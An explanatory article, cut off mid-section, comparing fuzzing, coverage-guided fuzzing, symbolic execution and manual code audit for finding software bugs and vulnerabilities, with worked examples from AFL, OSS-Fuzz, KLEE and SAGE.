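# Fuzzing and automated testing compared with human comprehension for finding software flaws

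## What are the ways of finding flaws in software?

Programmers and security researchers look for flaws in software either by reading code and reasoning about it or by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of machine-made inputs and watching for failures. Many of them believe that blind search with enough computing power finds more bugs than understanding does. In the abstract of his keynote *Reasons for the Unreasonable Success of Fuzzing* (2024), Thomas Dullien, who spent some twenty years in security research, recalls that the hackers of his youth used "fuzz-tester" as an insult for people who could not find bugs by reading code. At about 19 he wrote a fuzzer for a paying client but was too proud to use it himself. He now thinks he would have been much more effective if he had fuzzed earlier and harder.

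Other practitioners have found cases where the claim fails. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, exploited 8 of 54 vulnerabilities whether it ran on 3 processor cores for 12 hours or on 50 cores for 24 hours. The claim's meaning has also changed recently. The 2026 post *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* ties it to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which concluded from decades of AI research that data and computing power beat built-in human expertise. But in that post, language models search for flaws by reading source code, so the computing power produces something that looks a lot like understanding.

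People who study AI models cite the claim because they face a similar choice between testing a model from outside and working out how it computes its outputs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats the outside testing of AI as a branch of security testing. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might systematically block tricks that testers can now discover only by trying them. That hope looks weaker if blind search works better than understanding even for programs whose source code anyone can read.

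### Bugs, vulnerabilities and a small parser

A bug is any program behaviour that differs from what the program should do. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to break a security guarantee, such as the guarantee that only a record's owner can delete it. The distinction matters when counting bugs, because a thousand crashes may include few vulnerabilities or none. Williamson's Stanford lecture *Testing for Vulnerabilities* (2023) describes a vulnerability as a disproof by counterexample, because the guarantee covers all inputs and a single bad input refutes it.

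Much of the search for flaws focuses on parsers, the parts of a program that take incoming data apart, because they must handle whatever strangers send them. Microsoft Windows alone supports over 360 file formats, according to *Fuzzing*, a review of the field (Godefroid, 2020). The following invented parser, much shorter than a real one, handles a request for a server to delete a record.

```
handle(message, user):
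    command = bytes 1 to 4 of message
    length  = byte 5 of message          (a number from 0 to 255)
    text    = all remaining bytes

    if command is "DELE":
        buffer = space for 64 bytes
        copy `length` bytes of text into buffer
        if user is logged in:
            delete the record that buffer names
```

It has three flaws. If the length field is above 64, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever follows it in memory. If the length field is 60 but only 10 bytes of text follow, the copy includes 50 bytes that aren't part of the message. The permission check confirms that the user has logged in, when it should confirm that the user owns the record.

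### Six methods

In a **manual audit**, a person reads source code, or machine code where the source is missing, and argues that some input could do harm. *Modern Security Vulnerability Discovery* (Adams, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes how auditors at the security firm NCC Group work. They first identify which parts of the program an attacker can reach. Then they either search those parts for risky operations, such as copies, and trace backwards to see whether an attacker controls the data, or begin where the program starts and slowly build up an understanding of everything. Searching for risky operations is quicker but can return many harmless hits. Reading everything takes far longer, but it often finds many more vulnerabilities and can reveal mistakes peculiar to that program. In the parser, either kind of auditor would stop at the copy and ask how large `length` can get.

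**Static analysis** uses a tool to do part of this reading. The tool compares code with known error patterns without running it, and lists suspicious places. Williamson shows a query for one such tool, CodeQL, that looks for calls to a certain copying routine whose size argument comes from untrusted data. The query led to the discovery of a real overflow in the kernel of Apple's operating systems. The same kind of query would flag the copy in the parser. Godefroid rates these tools as fast and good at finding shallow bugs, but they raise false alarms and miss some bugs.

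**Black-box fuzzing** tests a program by running it, without examining its code, and usually starts from valid sample inputs called seeds. The fuzzer changes a few bytes of a seed at random, runs the program on the result, and repeats. It reports the inputs that made the program fail, so a developer can reproduce each failure. Godefroid's sample fuzzer changes at most about one byte in a thousand, because a program will reject a badly garbled file before any interesting code runs. Suppose the seed is a valid delete message. If a random change hits the length byte, the new value has about a three in four chance of exceeding 64, which makes the copy overflow. Without a seed, the fuzzer must produce the four letters "DELE" by luck, with a chance of about one in four billion per attempt.

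**Coverage-guided fuzzing** adds light instrumentation that records which parts of the code each input reaches. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates it further. If a parser checks for a command letter by letter, an input with the correct first letter gets one comparison further than the rest, so the fuzzer can build up the command one letter at a time.

**Symbolic execution** calculates inputs instead of guessing them. It runs the program on an ordinary input while treating the input's values as unknowns, and collects the condition at every branch. It then reverses one of these conditions and passes the set to a solver, which finds an input that makes the program take the other branch. Godefroid's example is a program that fails only when *x* + 3 = 13. A run with *x* = 0 gives the condition *x* + 3 ≠ 13. Reversing it and solving gives *x* = 10, which triggers the failure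 on the next run. A random 32-bit guess would have one chance in 2³² of doing so. For the parser, the solver would produce "DELE" directly, and then a length above 64. In large programs, the number of paths grows too quickly to solve them all.

**Differential testing** gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike, such as two parsers for one message format, or the old and new versions of one parser. It produces a list of inputs on which the programs disagree. A person still has to work out which program is wrong.

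| Method | Copy past the buffer | Read past the message | Wrong permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual audit | Yes, with care | Yes, with care | Yes, if the auditor knows who may delete |
| Static analysis | Yes, a standard pattern | Often | Only with a rule for this program |
| Black-box fuzzing | Yes, from a good seed | Only with added memory checks | No |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Yes, even from poor seeds | Only with added memory checks | No |
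| Symbolic execution | Yes | Yes, if it checks every read | No |
| Differential testing | If the other parser rejects the message | If the other parser rejects the message | If the other parser checks ownership |

### The oracle problem

More computing power would not change the "No" entries in the last column. A fuzzer logged in as a test user could delete other people's records millions of times, and every run would end normally. A test can find a flaw only if there is a way to tell that the result is wrong, which testers call an oracle. Most programs have no complete oracle, because it would have to give the right output for every input.

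Classic fuzzing uses a crude oracle, under which a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) gives the example of a Java compiler that, when given a program, outputs the Gettysburg Address in Latin. It would pass as long as it did not crash. However, the tester needs no description of correct behaviour, and the same oracle works for any program.

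Even among memory errors, many don't cause a crash. When the parser copies 70 bytes into its 64-byte buffer, the six extra bytes may land somewhere unimportant, and the program carries on. Developers can compile checks called sanitizers into the program so that a silent error becomes a visible failure as soon as it happens. In one technique that Adams and colleagues describe, extra code fills memory with invalid addresses when the program releases it, so that any later attempt to use those contents as an address stops the program. Adams and colleagues otherwise defend manual work, but they consider many of the bugs that such tools expose very hard to find through static analysis or even manual review.

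Williamson's lecture includes an example of how much a sanitizer adds. He wrote a fuzzer for a storage component of the Chrome browser, and it soon triggered a report from AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer. The program had read four bytes from a 480-byte block of memory that it had already released. The report listed where the code had allocated, released and read the block, but a person still had to work out why the read was wrong. The code failed to check whether a new transaction's number was already in use, so it accepted the new transaction and discarded the old one while another part of the program still relied on it. The fuzzer did not need any information about what a transaction is to trigger the error.

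Assertions can catch more than memory errors. An assertion is a statement in the code of a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it, and the program stops if it does not. Williamson's example, for a parser of JSON (a common text format for data), is to read the text, write out the result, read that output, and assert that the two readings are equal. This catches garbled data that would never cause a crash. In the invented parser, a developer could assert just before the deletion that the user owns the record. Fuzzing with several users' accounts would then quickly expose the faulty permission check. But the developer has to know the rule and think to assert it, and someone who had thought of it would probably have written the check correctly.

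Comparing the outputs of two programs partly avoids this problem, because each program serves as the oracle for the other and nobody has to spell out the rule. It works only where a second implementation exists and does not share the mistake. If both parsers check only for a login, they agree, and the flaw stays hidden. The case for human readers is strongest for flaws that have no ready oracle.

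### The 1990 study

Fuzzing got its name from a class project at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, who taught operating systems there, was using a Unix computer over a telephone line, and noise on the line added stray characters to what he typed. He expected the stray characters but was surprised that they crashed ordinary programs. He offered the problem to his students as a project. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing*, three teams attempted it and one succeeded.

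Random testing is older than fuzzing. Programmers were already feeding random inputs to programs in the punch-card era of the 1950s, as *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* attributes fuzzing's novelty to combining random input that assumes nothing about the program with a pass-or-fail rule so simple that testers can automate the whole process and compare results across programs and vendors.

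Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, tested 88 utilities, the everyday programs that come with a Unix system, such as editors, compilers and mail programs. They fed most of them streams of 1,000 to 100,000 random characters, some with unprintable characters and some without. They covered seven versions of Unix, but tried only one program on one of them. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Vi and emacs, then the most popular screen editors, were among the programs that failed.

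The students then debugged the failures, which required them to understand the code. One of the most common causes was the invented parser's first flaw, a loop that fills an array without checking where the array ends. The ftp and telnet programs crashed because they used an input routine that cannot check bounds, the same routine the Internet worm of 1988 had used to enter many machines. Random characters also crashed csh, a command shell, on one system. The researchers read the code and saw that the shell passed the user's text to a printing routine as formatting instructions. They used this knowledge to write a longer string by hand, which hung the shell on most of the systems. That hang was the only failure in the study that automatic testing had not produced.

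The study is only suggestive evidence about how blind search compares with understanding, because nobody audited the same utilities by hand. The closest comparison is with IBM's AIX, a version of Unix that had gone through commercial product testing, where 12 of 49 utilities still failed on random input. Random input therefore found errors that conventional testing had missed, with very little effort. Miller and colleagues presented the method as a complement to existing procedures, and wrote that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a given program.

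The method still finds flaws. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) repeated the tests with much the same simple tools and found that 12% of the utilities failed on Linux, 16% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD, another Unix system. It also tested 14 utilities that programmers had rewritten in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and 3 of them hung. Some of the bugs on the three systems had been in the code for years, and regular use of basic fuzzing could have caught them much earlier. At least part of fuzzing's success therefore comes from testing code that nobody had checked by any method.

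## How does a fuzzer find bugs without understanding the program?

Coverage-guided fuzzers carry information from one run to the next, unlike the fuzzer in Miller's experiments. Zalewski (2014) announced the best-known of them, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), in *(kind of) new tool*, a post to a security mailing list. Its successor, AFL++, works the same way, as does libFuzzer, which saves time by repeatedly calling one function of the program within a single process. None of the three needs a description of what the program is for.

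### The loop

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, set out AFL's loop, which looks roughly like this:

```
queue = the seed inputs
repeat until someone stops the fuzzer:
    parent = choose an input from the queue
    n = decide how many variants to make
    repeat n times:
        child = parent with some bytes changed
        run the program on child and record its steps
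        if the program crashes: save child as a crash
        else if child caused a new step: add child to the queue
```

Each step that AFL records is an edge, a jump from one block of code to another. A block is a stretch of code between branches that runs from start to finish. AFL goes through the queue in order but skips most of it. For every edge, it picks a small, fast-running input that crosses that edge as its favourite. According to Zalewski's design notes, now AFL++'s *Technical Details*, favourites usually make up 10–20% of the queue. While AFL still has new favourites to try, it skips 99% of the other inputs.

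AFL first mutates the parent systematically, flipping its bits one after another, adding and subtracting small numbers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as 0 and the largest possible integer. It then makes several random changes at a time and splices pieces of different inputs together. The systematic stage may be a poor use of time. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) notes that on many programs AFL covers more code and finds more crashes without it.

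Speed matters because nearly all variants reveal nothing useful. AFL loads the program once, pauses it, and clones the paused copy for each input, which usually makes fast programs run 1.5 to 2 times faster. By default, it stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as normal.

To record edges, AFL's compiler inserts a few instructions at every branch point. With plainer names, the formula in Zalewski's design notes is:

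```
position = current ^ (previous >> 1)
counters[position] = counters[position] + 1
```

Each block gets a random number when the program is compiled. The inserted code shifts the previous block's number right by one bit, then combines it with the current block's number using exclusive or (^), which compares two numbers bit by bit. The result is the edge's position in an array of 65,536 counters, and the code adds one to the counter there. Suppose block A is number 12 and block B is number 10. A jump from A to B gives 10 ^ 6 = 12, and a jump from B to A gives 12 ^ 5 = 9. Without the shift, both jumps would give 6, and AFL would count them as the same edge. Zalewski's early post *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* has the formula without the shift, so he apparently added it later.

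Two edges can still share a counter by chance. Zalewski estimates that 7% of edges collide in a program with 10,000 branch points and 30% in one with 50,000. If a new edge shares a counter with an old one, AFL may miss it.

AFL also tracks roughly how often an input crosses each edge, sorting the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It queues an input that runs a block twice when all earlier ones ran it once, but going from 47 runs of a loop to 48 adds nothing new. Suppose the invented parser from the previous section copies one byte at a time in a loop. Copying 20 bytes instead of 10 crosses no new edge, but it moves the count into a higher bucket, so AFL keeps the input that came closer to overflowing the buffer. In Zalewski's experience, changes in counts account for 70–90% of the queue.

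When a sanitizer stops the program and prints its report, AFL only registers a crash and saves the input. One bug can produce thousands of such inputs, so AFL has to remove duplicates. It counts a crash as unique if it crossed an edge that no earlier crash had crossed, or missed an edge that all earlier crashes had crossed. Grouping crashes by the address where they happened would merge unrelated bugs that crash in the same copying routine. Grouping them by the chain of function calls could count one bug many times, because the program may reach the faulty line by many routes. Zalewski concedes that AFL's rule still inflates the count early in a run, so the number of "unique crashes" a fuzzer reports is not the number of bugs it has found.

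### The arithmetic of a four-byte header

The invented parser accepts a delete request only if it starts with the four letters "DELE". Suppose it checks them one at a time, so that each correct letter leads to a new edge, and the fuzzer always changes the right position. A random byte is correct with probability 1/256, so the fuzzer needs 256 tries on average to find the first letter. It keeps that input and starts on the second letter. The whole header takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. Without feedback, the fuzzer must guess all four letters at once, which takes about 256⁴ = 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion tries. At 500 runs a second, the fuzzer needs about two seconds with feedback and 99 days without it. A fifth letter would add 256 tries with feedback, but would multiply the total by 256 without it.

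A real fuzzer has no information about which position matters. Böhme and colleagues describe a program that crashes only on the word "bad!" and a fuzzer that changes one of the four characters at random. Each try has a 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024 chance of getting the next character right, so the crash takes about 4,096 tries. By the same reasoning, a four-byte header in a 1,000-byte file would take about a million tries, which is one reason AFL trims its inputs. If the program compares all four bytes in a single instruction, a partly correct header adds no coverage, and the fuzzer loses the advantage of finding the bytes one at a time.

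### Power schedules

The figure of 4,096 also depends on the fuzzer moving on as soon as it makes progress. In practice, AFL sets beforehand how many variants to make from each parent. Böhme and colleagues call this number the parent's energy, and the rule for setting it a power schedule.

They model fuzzing as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state is a path through the program, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that mutating an input that takes path *i* produces one that takes path *j*. *E* is the expected number of variants needed to reach path *j* from path *i*. The first variant succeeds with probability *p*ᵢⱼ, and otherwise the fuzzer has used one try and starts again. So *E* = *p*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)(*E* + 1), which gives *E* = 1/*p*ᵢⱼ. This would be the ideal energy, but nobody knows *p*ᵢⱼ in advance.

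AFL gives a parent about the same large energy every time, often 80,000 variants. In the "bad!" example, a constant energy of 65,536 takes about 262,000 tries in total, 64 times as many as necessary. Many of the variants also follow paths that others have already followed. When Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, 30% of the paths received only one input each, while 10% received between 1,000 and 100,000. The paths that receive the most inputs are often the ones that reject invalid files.

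Their modified fuzzer, AFLFast, starts with little energy and raises it. One of its schedules is:

*p*(*i*) = 0 if *f*(*i*) > *μ*, and otherwise min( (*α*(*i*)/*β*) · 2^*s*(*i*), *M* )

Here *p*(*i*) is the energy for the input that takes path *i*, *f*(*i*) is the number of inputs so far that took that path, and *μ* is the average of *f* over all known paths. *α*(*i*) is the energy AFL itself would choose, *β* is a constant that reduces it, *s*(*i*) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen this parent, and *M* is an upper limit. The fuzzer therefore skips a path that has had more inputs than average, and doubles the number of variants it makes for a rare path at each visit. In the "bad!" example it makes 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 variants. The total is 1,023, almost the number it is expected to need to find one letter.

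In 24-hour tests on GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, AFLFast exposed nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. AFL missed three of them in eight runs and took about seven times as long to expose the other six. Böhme and colleagues expect that AFL would find the remaining three with more time, because AFLFast makes the same kinds of mutation and only distributes them differently. The model may not account for all of the speed-up, since *FairFuzz* (2017) mentions that AFL's creator matched AFLFast on some benchmarks just by leaving out AFL's systematic stage.

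### Valid images from the word "hello"

Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) shows how much a fuzzer can achieve using feedback. He gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it test djpeg, a small program that decodes JPEG images. Djpeg rejected the file immediately. One of AFL's first variants happened to begin with the byte 255, as every JPEG file does. Djpeg rejected this variant too, but followed a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the variant. One of its descendants also had the correct second byte, and djpeg reported that this file ended too early.

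AFL went on like this for several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, gradually assembling the markers and tables that a JPEG file needs. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, it produced its first valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. Starting from this image, it soon produced many others that were more varied. Zalewski had not adapted AFL to images, and he reports that it can also produce valid shell scripts and GIF files. He expected less success with PNG images, because a brute-force tool can't get past some checks that test many bytes at once.

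### Access without comprehension

When AFL found the JPEG header, it had only an array of counters, whose positions come from random numbers. AFL would work just as well if the compiler drew different numbers, though different edges would collide. Nothing in the array indicates that one edge belongs to a header check and another to an error message. Zalewski's statement that AFL "actually realized its significance" after finding the header is therefore wrong if taken literally. He is more careful in his design notes, where he calls the mutations "nominally blind".

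The people who wrote djpeg supplied the knowledge of the JPEG format. They had written a check for each part of the format, and each time an input passed a check, it reached new code. AFL got past the checks one at a time and filled its queue with JPEG files, without producing a description of the format.

AFL detects some structure in its inputs. During the systematic stage it identifies bytes that have no effect on the program's path, and it may skip them for the rest of that stage. It also looks for runs of neighbouring bytes that all change the path in the same way, since the program probably compares such a run with a fixed value. This could be called a very basic understanding of the input format, but it includes nothing about what the program should do. In the invented parser, deleting another user's record crosses the same edges as deleting one's own, because the ownership check that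 would have added a branch is missing. So the fuzzer has no oracle for this flaw, and its feedback does not guide it towards the flaw either.

Miller's fuzzer tested programs from the outside, but AFL needs internal information from every run. It can get this information without source code by running the machine code in an emulator. AFL's results are therefore good evidence that a search can succeed without comprehension, but they do little to show that testers can manage without access to a program's internals.

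### How much the feedback adds

Removing only the coverage information from a fuzzer, while keeping its mutations, would isolate the effect of the feedback. AFL has an option for this, which *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) uses to turn AFL into a black-box fuzzer. Zalewski's design notes include a comparison of this kind on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to files. He ran the comparison once from a dummy text file and once from a valid list of changes, and counted the blocks of code the fuzzer reached.

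| Feedback | Blocks reached from a dummy file | Blocks reached from a valid file |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only, no fuzzing | 156 | 624 |
| None | 228 | 1,101 |
| Blocks | 855 | 1,255 |
| Edges | 1,452 | 1,259 |
| Edges and counts | 1,765 | 1,452 |

Starting from the dummy file, blind fuzzing added 72 blocks and AFL's full method added 1,609, about 22 times as many. Starting from the valid file, they added 477 and 828, a factor of only 1.7. A fuzzer seems to need feedback much less when it has a good seed. However, Zalewski also removed the random mutations for the second experiment, which may explain part of the difference. The figures come from a single program and from the tool's own author. They also provide little evidence about finding bugs, since the second experiment produced one crash with full feedback and none without, and he gives no crash counts for the first.

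Coverage feedback helped only when the fuzzer also kept a large queue of inputs. Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and changed it step by step to increase its coverage. In Zalewski's tests, this was hardly better than blind fuzzing.

The gain can also be small when a bug depends more on the program's state than on which code runs. In *From Coverage to Causes*, Ganguly and Menzies (2025) studied V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They took 160 inputs known to trigger vulnerabilities and about 3,000 harmless ones, and kept only those that increased coverage. On average, this kept about 22% of the dangerous inputs and nearly half of the harmless ones. In one of their examples, a function containing a simple loop calls itself repeatedly. A single pass covers all of its code, but the crash happens only after many repetitions force V8 to recompile the function while it is running.

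A fuzzer could still find vulnerabilities among that 78%, because it saves any input that crashes the program, whatever its coverage. The harm comes earlier, when the fuzzer throws away inputs that were close to causing a crash. Ganguly and Menzies propose a rival method, so they have an interest in showing the weaknesses of coverage. They didn't test whether blind fuzzing would do any better on V8.

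Feedback also takes time. *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) measured AFL and Driller, a fuzzer that adds symbolic execution, and found that both spend most of their time running and tracing inputs that add no coverage. A black-box fuzzer can use that time for more runs. When feedback slows each run and rarely points towards a bug, black-box fuzzing may be the better choice.

### OSS-Fuzz

The largest body of results comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run for open-source projects since December 2016. It combines the fuzzers libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz with sanitizers, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the projects use libFuzzer, alone or with other fuzzers.

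A project's developers supply build instructions and harnesses, small programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), the fuzzing service then, by default, builds the latest version of the project once a day, fuzzes it, and checks whether earlier bugs are gone. When it finds a crash, it files a report that stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug.

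*OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects after five months, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. The service was then processing 10 trillion inputs a day. At that rate for all five months, it would have processed about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug. Most bugs found this way are crashes and memory errors, but the paper also mentions an arithmetic error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

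By August 2023, Google counted over 10,000 fixed vulnerabilities and over 1,000 projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* gave a total of over 11,000 vulnerabilities in November 2024. Google's most recent specific figures, from May 2025, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), from July 2026, gave only "tens of thousands of bugs". If the bug totals include the vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the bugs were vulnerabilities in both 2017 and 2025.

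An independent count gave roughly the same result. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) collected 72,660 reports from the service's public tracker and found that developers had fixed 56,173 of them. The rest include open reports, bugs developers could not fix and failures nobody could reproduce. Kilian and Ingram, who work at Google, claim a false-positive rate near zero. That is plausible for crashes, since each comes with an input that caused it, but less clear for runs that take too long or use too much memory, which some projects don't regard as bugs.

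Shirai and colleagues also examined 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. Many of the bugs were already in the code when a project joined, like the old bugs in Miller's 2021 tests, and the service found them at a high rate in the early sessions. New code is the other main source of bugs. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhu and others, in which recent changes to the code had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. A person could have found some of these bugs by reading each change, but would have had to do so every day for more than 1,000 projects. Google estimated in 2023 that the service reached only about 30% of an average project's code.

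## Which program states do random and symbolic exploration fail to reach?

A fuzzer can miss a flaw because it never reaches the faulty code, or because it reaches that code only with harmless values. In an experiment on Java programs, Team Atlanta found that even with 50 cores, the fuzzer Jazzer never reached 46% of the 54 vulnerabilities and reached another 39% without triggering them. On half of the programs, it achieved 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes. Jazzer reached three more of the vulnerable places with 50 cores than with 3, but it exploited none of those three.

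### Where coverage gives no direction

Coverage feedback works when partial progress towards a flaw leads to new code. Often it doesn't.

The simplest obstacle is a magic value, a constant that the program compares with its input in a single instruction. As with the four-byte header in the previous section, a partly correct value adds no coverage, so the fuzzer has to guess the whole value at once.

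Checksums are harder to get past. A checksum is a number stored in a file and calculated from the rest of its contents. To detect damage, the program recalculates the number and rejects the file if the two differ. Almost any mutation of the data makes the stored checksum wrong. With a four-byte checksum, only about one mutated file in 4.3 billion passes by chance, and the program rejects all the others at the same check.

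Some failures occur only after several actions in a particular order. Suppose a server offers 20 commands and crashes after only one of the 20⁶ = 64 million possible six-command sequences. Once the fuzzer has tried every command, a sequence that starts with the right five commands may run no new code. The five commands change the state of the server's memory, but the coverage counters don't record that change.

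Coverage feedback can also fail to guide a fuzzer to a crash that depends on a count. Suppose the "bad!" program from the previous section checks all four letters, even after a mismatch, and crashes if it counts four matches. The fuzzer soon has four inputs with one correct letter each. Together they cover everything except the crash, so an input with two or three correct letters adds no coverage. Even when a loop does the counting, large counts are a problem because AFL puts every count of 128 or more in one bucket, so it treats 200 and 60,000 repetitions alike.

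Even the right input may not trigger a bug that depends on timing. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns or run at the same time. A race condition is a bug that depends on which thread accesses shared data first. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of 20 steps each in about 138 billion. An ordinary fuzzer changes the input but leaves the order to the operating system. Each thread may also execute the same code in harmful and harmless orders, in which case coverage doesn't distinguish them.

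*SysPro* (2026) illustrates how rare the harmful orders can be. It examines 19 previously reported bugs caused by races between processes (running programs). Running the faulty processes together repeatedly for two hours reproduced none of the bugs. The SysPro tool, given the same inputs, reproduced 18. But the tool also uses the text of the bug reports, so this result is not evidence that a tool could find unknown races equally well.

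### Solving for an input

Symbolic execution does not depend on gradual progress, because a solver can calculate a value that no partial match leads to. The earlier example, *x* + 3 = 13, had only one condition to reverse. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), in *Driller*, use an example much like this one, which has two:

```
read x
if x > 10:
    if x * x == 152399025:
        print "You win!"
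```

A run with *x* = 593 passes the first check and fails the second. Its path condition, the set of constraints an input must satisfy to follow this path, is *x* > 10 and *x*² ≠ 152,399,025. The solver query keeps the first constraint and negates the second, so the answer is *x* = 12,345 and not −12,345, which has the same square but is not greater than 10.

KLEE, a tool from Stanford University, starts with an unknown input instead of running the program on a specific one. At each branch that could go either way, it copies the program's state and follows both directions. Before each memory access, it uses the solver to check whether any value that fits the path condition would take the access out of bounds. It can therefore find an error on a path that an ordinary test would follow without triggering it.

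*KLEE*, by Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, describes such an error in pr, a Unix tool that lays out files for printing. To expand a tab, pr writes *T* − (*position* mod *T*) characters into a buffer of *T* bytes, where *T* is the tab width. With *T* = 8 and a position of 3, it writes 5 characters. But backspaces can make the position negative, and in the C language the remainder of a negative number can be negative. At position −3, pr writes 8 − (−3) = 11 characters into 8 bytes. A test with an ordinary tab could execute the faulty line without revealing the bug, which had been in pr since at least 1992.

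Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic tools of many Unix systems. KLEE's tests covered 84.5% of the programs' lines, while the developers' own tests, built up over 15 years, covered 67.7%. KLEE found ten bugs, mostly crashes from memory errors. On 15 of the programs, Cadar and colleagues also tried purely random inputs, which covered less than the developers' tests. They did not compare KLEE with a coverage-guided fuzzer. The developers' tests usually also check whether the output is correct, which coverage doesn't measure, while KLEE by itself detects only low-level errors and failed assertions.

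Microsoft used symbolic execution on much larger programs. Its tool SAGE starts with a valid file, records one run, and reverses the conditions along that path one at a time, so a single computationally intensive run can produce thousands of new tests. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008), in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, report that SAGE found a serious flaw in how Windows read animated cursors, which extensive black-box fuzzing and static analysis had missed. SAGE had no description of the file format and needed 7,706 tests and a little over seven and a half hours. An outside researcher had already reported the flaw to Microsoft.

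The results from regular use are stronger evidence. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, credit SAGE with a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so the other methods had usually missed the bugs it found. This kind of testing took a lot of computing time, with Microsoft using more than 500 machine-years between 2007 and 2013.

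### The cost of solving

Each independent branch can double the number of paths. Ten branches give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion. A loop can add a new path each time it repeats. When Cadar and colleagues limited KLEE to one gigabyte of memory, it tracked up to 95,982 unfinished paths at once in hostid, a program that only prints the computer's ID number.

The solver is also slow. In a test on Coreutils programs, it took up 92% of KLEE's running time before Cadar and colleagues changed KLEE to send it only the conditions that bear on a query and to reuse earlier answers where possible. For the same work, these changes cut the average number of queries from 13,717 to 699 and the average time from 300 seconds to 20. Shortcuts like these don't help with every condition. A program may check a cryptographic hash, for example, which is designed so that nobody can work backwards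 from the result to the input.

Random testing might therefore find more in the same time because each test takes so little time. Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, calculate when this happens. They divide a program's possible inputs into *k* groups, so that either every input in a group reveals an error or none does. A random test takes one unit of time. A systematic test takes *c* units, but the ideal systematic tester never tests the same group twice. Both testers aim to reach groups that together contain a share *x* of all inputs.

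Each systematic test adds 1/*k* of the inputs on average, so the systematic tester needs *ckx* units of time. Random testing slows down as it goes, because more and more tests land in groups it has already tried. If group *i* contains a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs, *n* random tests all miss it with a probability of about *e*^(−*np*ᵢ). The expected share of inputs in groups not yet tested is the sum of *p*ᵢ*e*^(−*np*ᵢ) over all groups. Each term is largest when *p*ᵢ = 1/*n*, where it equals 1/(*en*), so the sum is at most *k*/(*en*). Random testing therefore reaches its target after at most about *k*/(*e*(1 − *x*)) tests. The systematic tester can be faster only if *ckx* is below this number, which means that

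*c* < 1 / (*ex*(1 − *x*))

For *x* = 90%, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds. SAGE averaged about 3.6 seconds per test in the cursor experiment, about 360 times as long as a 10-millisecond test. But the limit rises steeply as *x* approaches 100%, reaching about 368 at 99.9%. So slow analysis may be worthwhile for the last small fraction of inputs, after fast tests have covered the rest.

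The model assumes a perfect oracle and errors that occur every time, which excludes most race conditions. Unlike AFL, its random tester doesn't learn from earlier runs, and no real tool is as thorough as its systematic tester. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015), Böhme and Paul simulate a tester that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when those are expected to discover more per unit of time. It did at least about as well as either strategy alone. They also found that systematic tests can take much longer to run and still be as efficient as random ones when the inputs fall into a few huge groups and very many tiny ones. Many parsers are probably like this, because they reject most random inputs for the same few reasons.

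### Getting past the checks

Magic values turned out to be fairly easy to handle. The compiler can split a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons, which reduces the expected number of tries from 4.3 billion to about a thousand. AFL++ offers this as an option.

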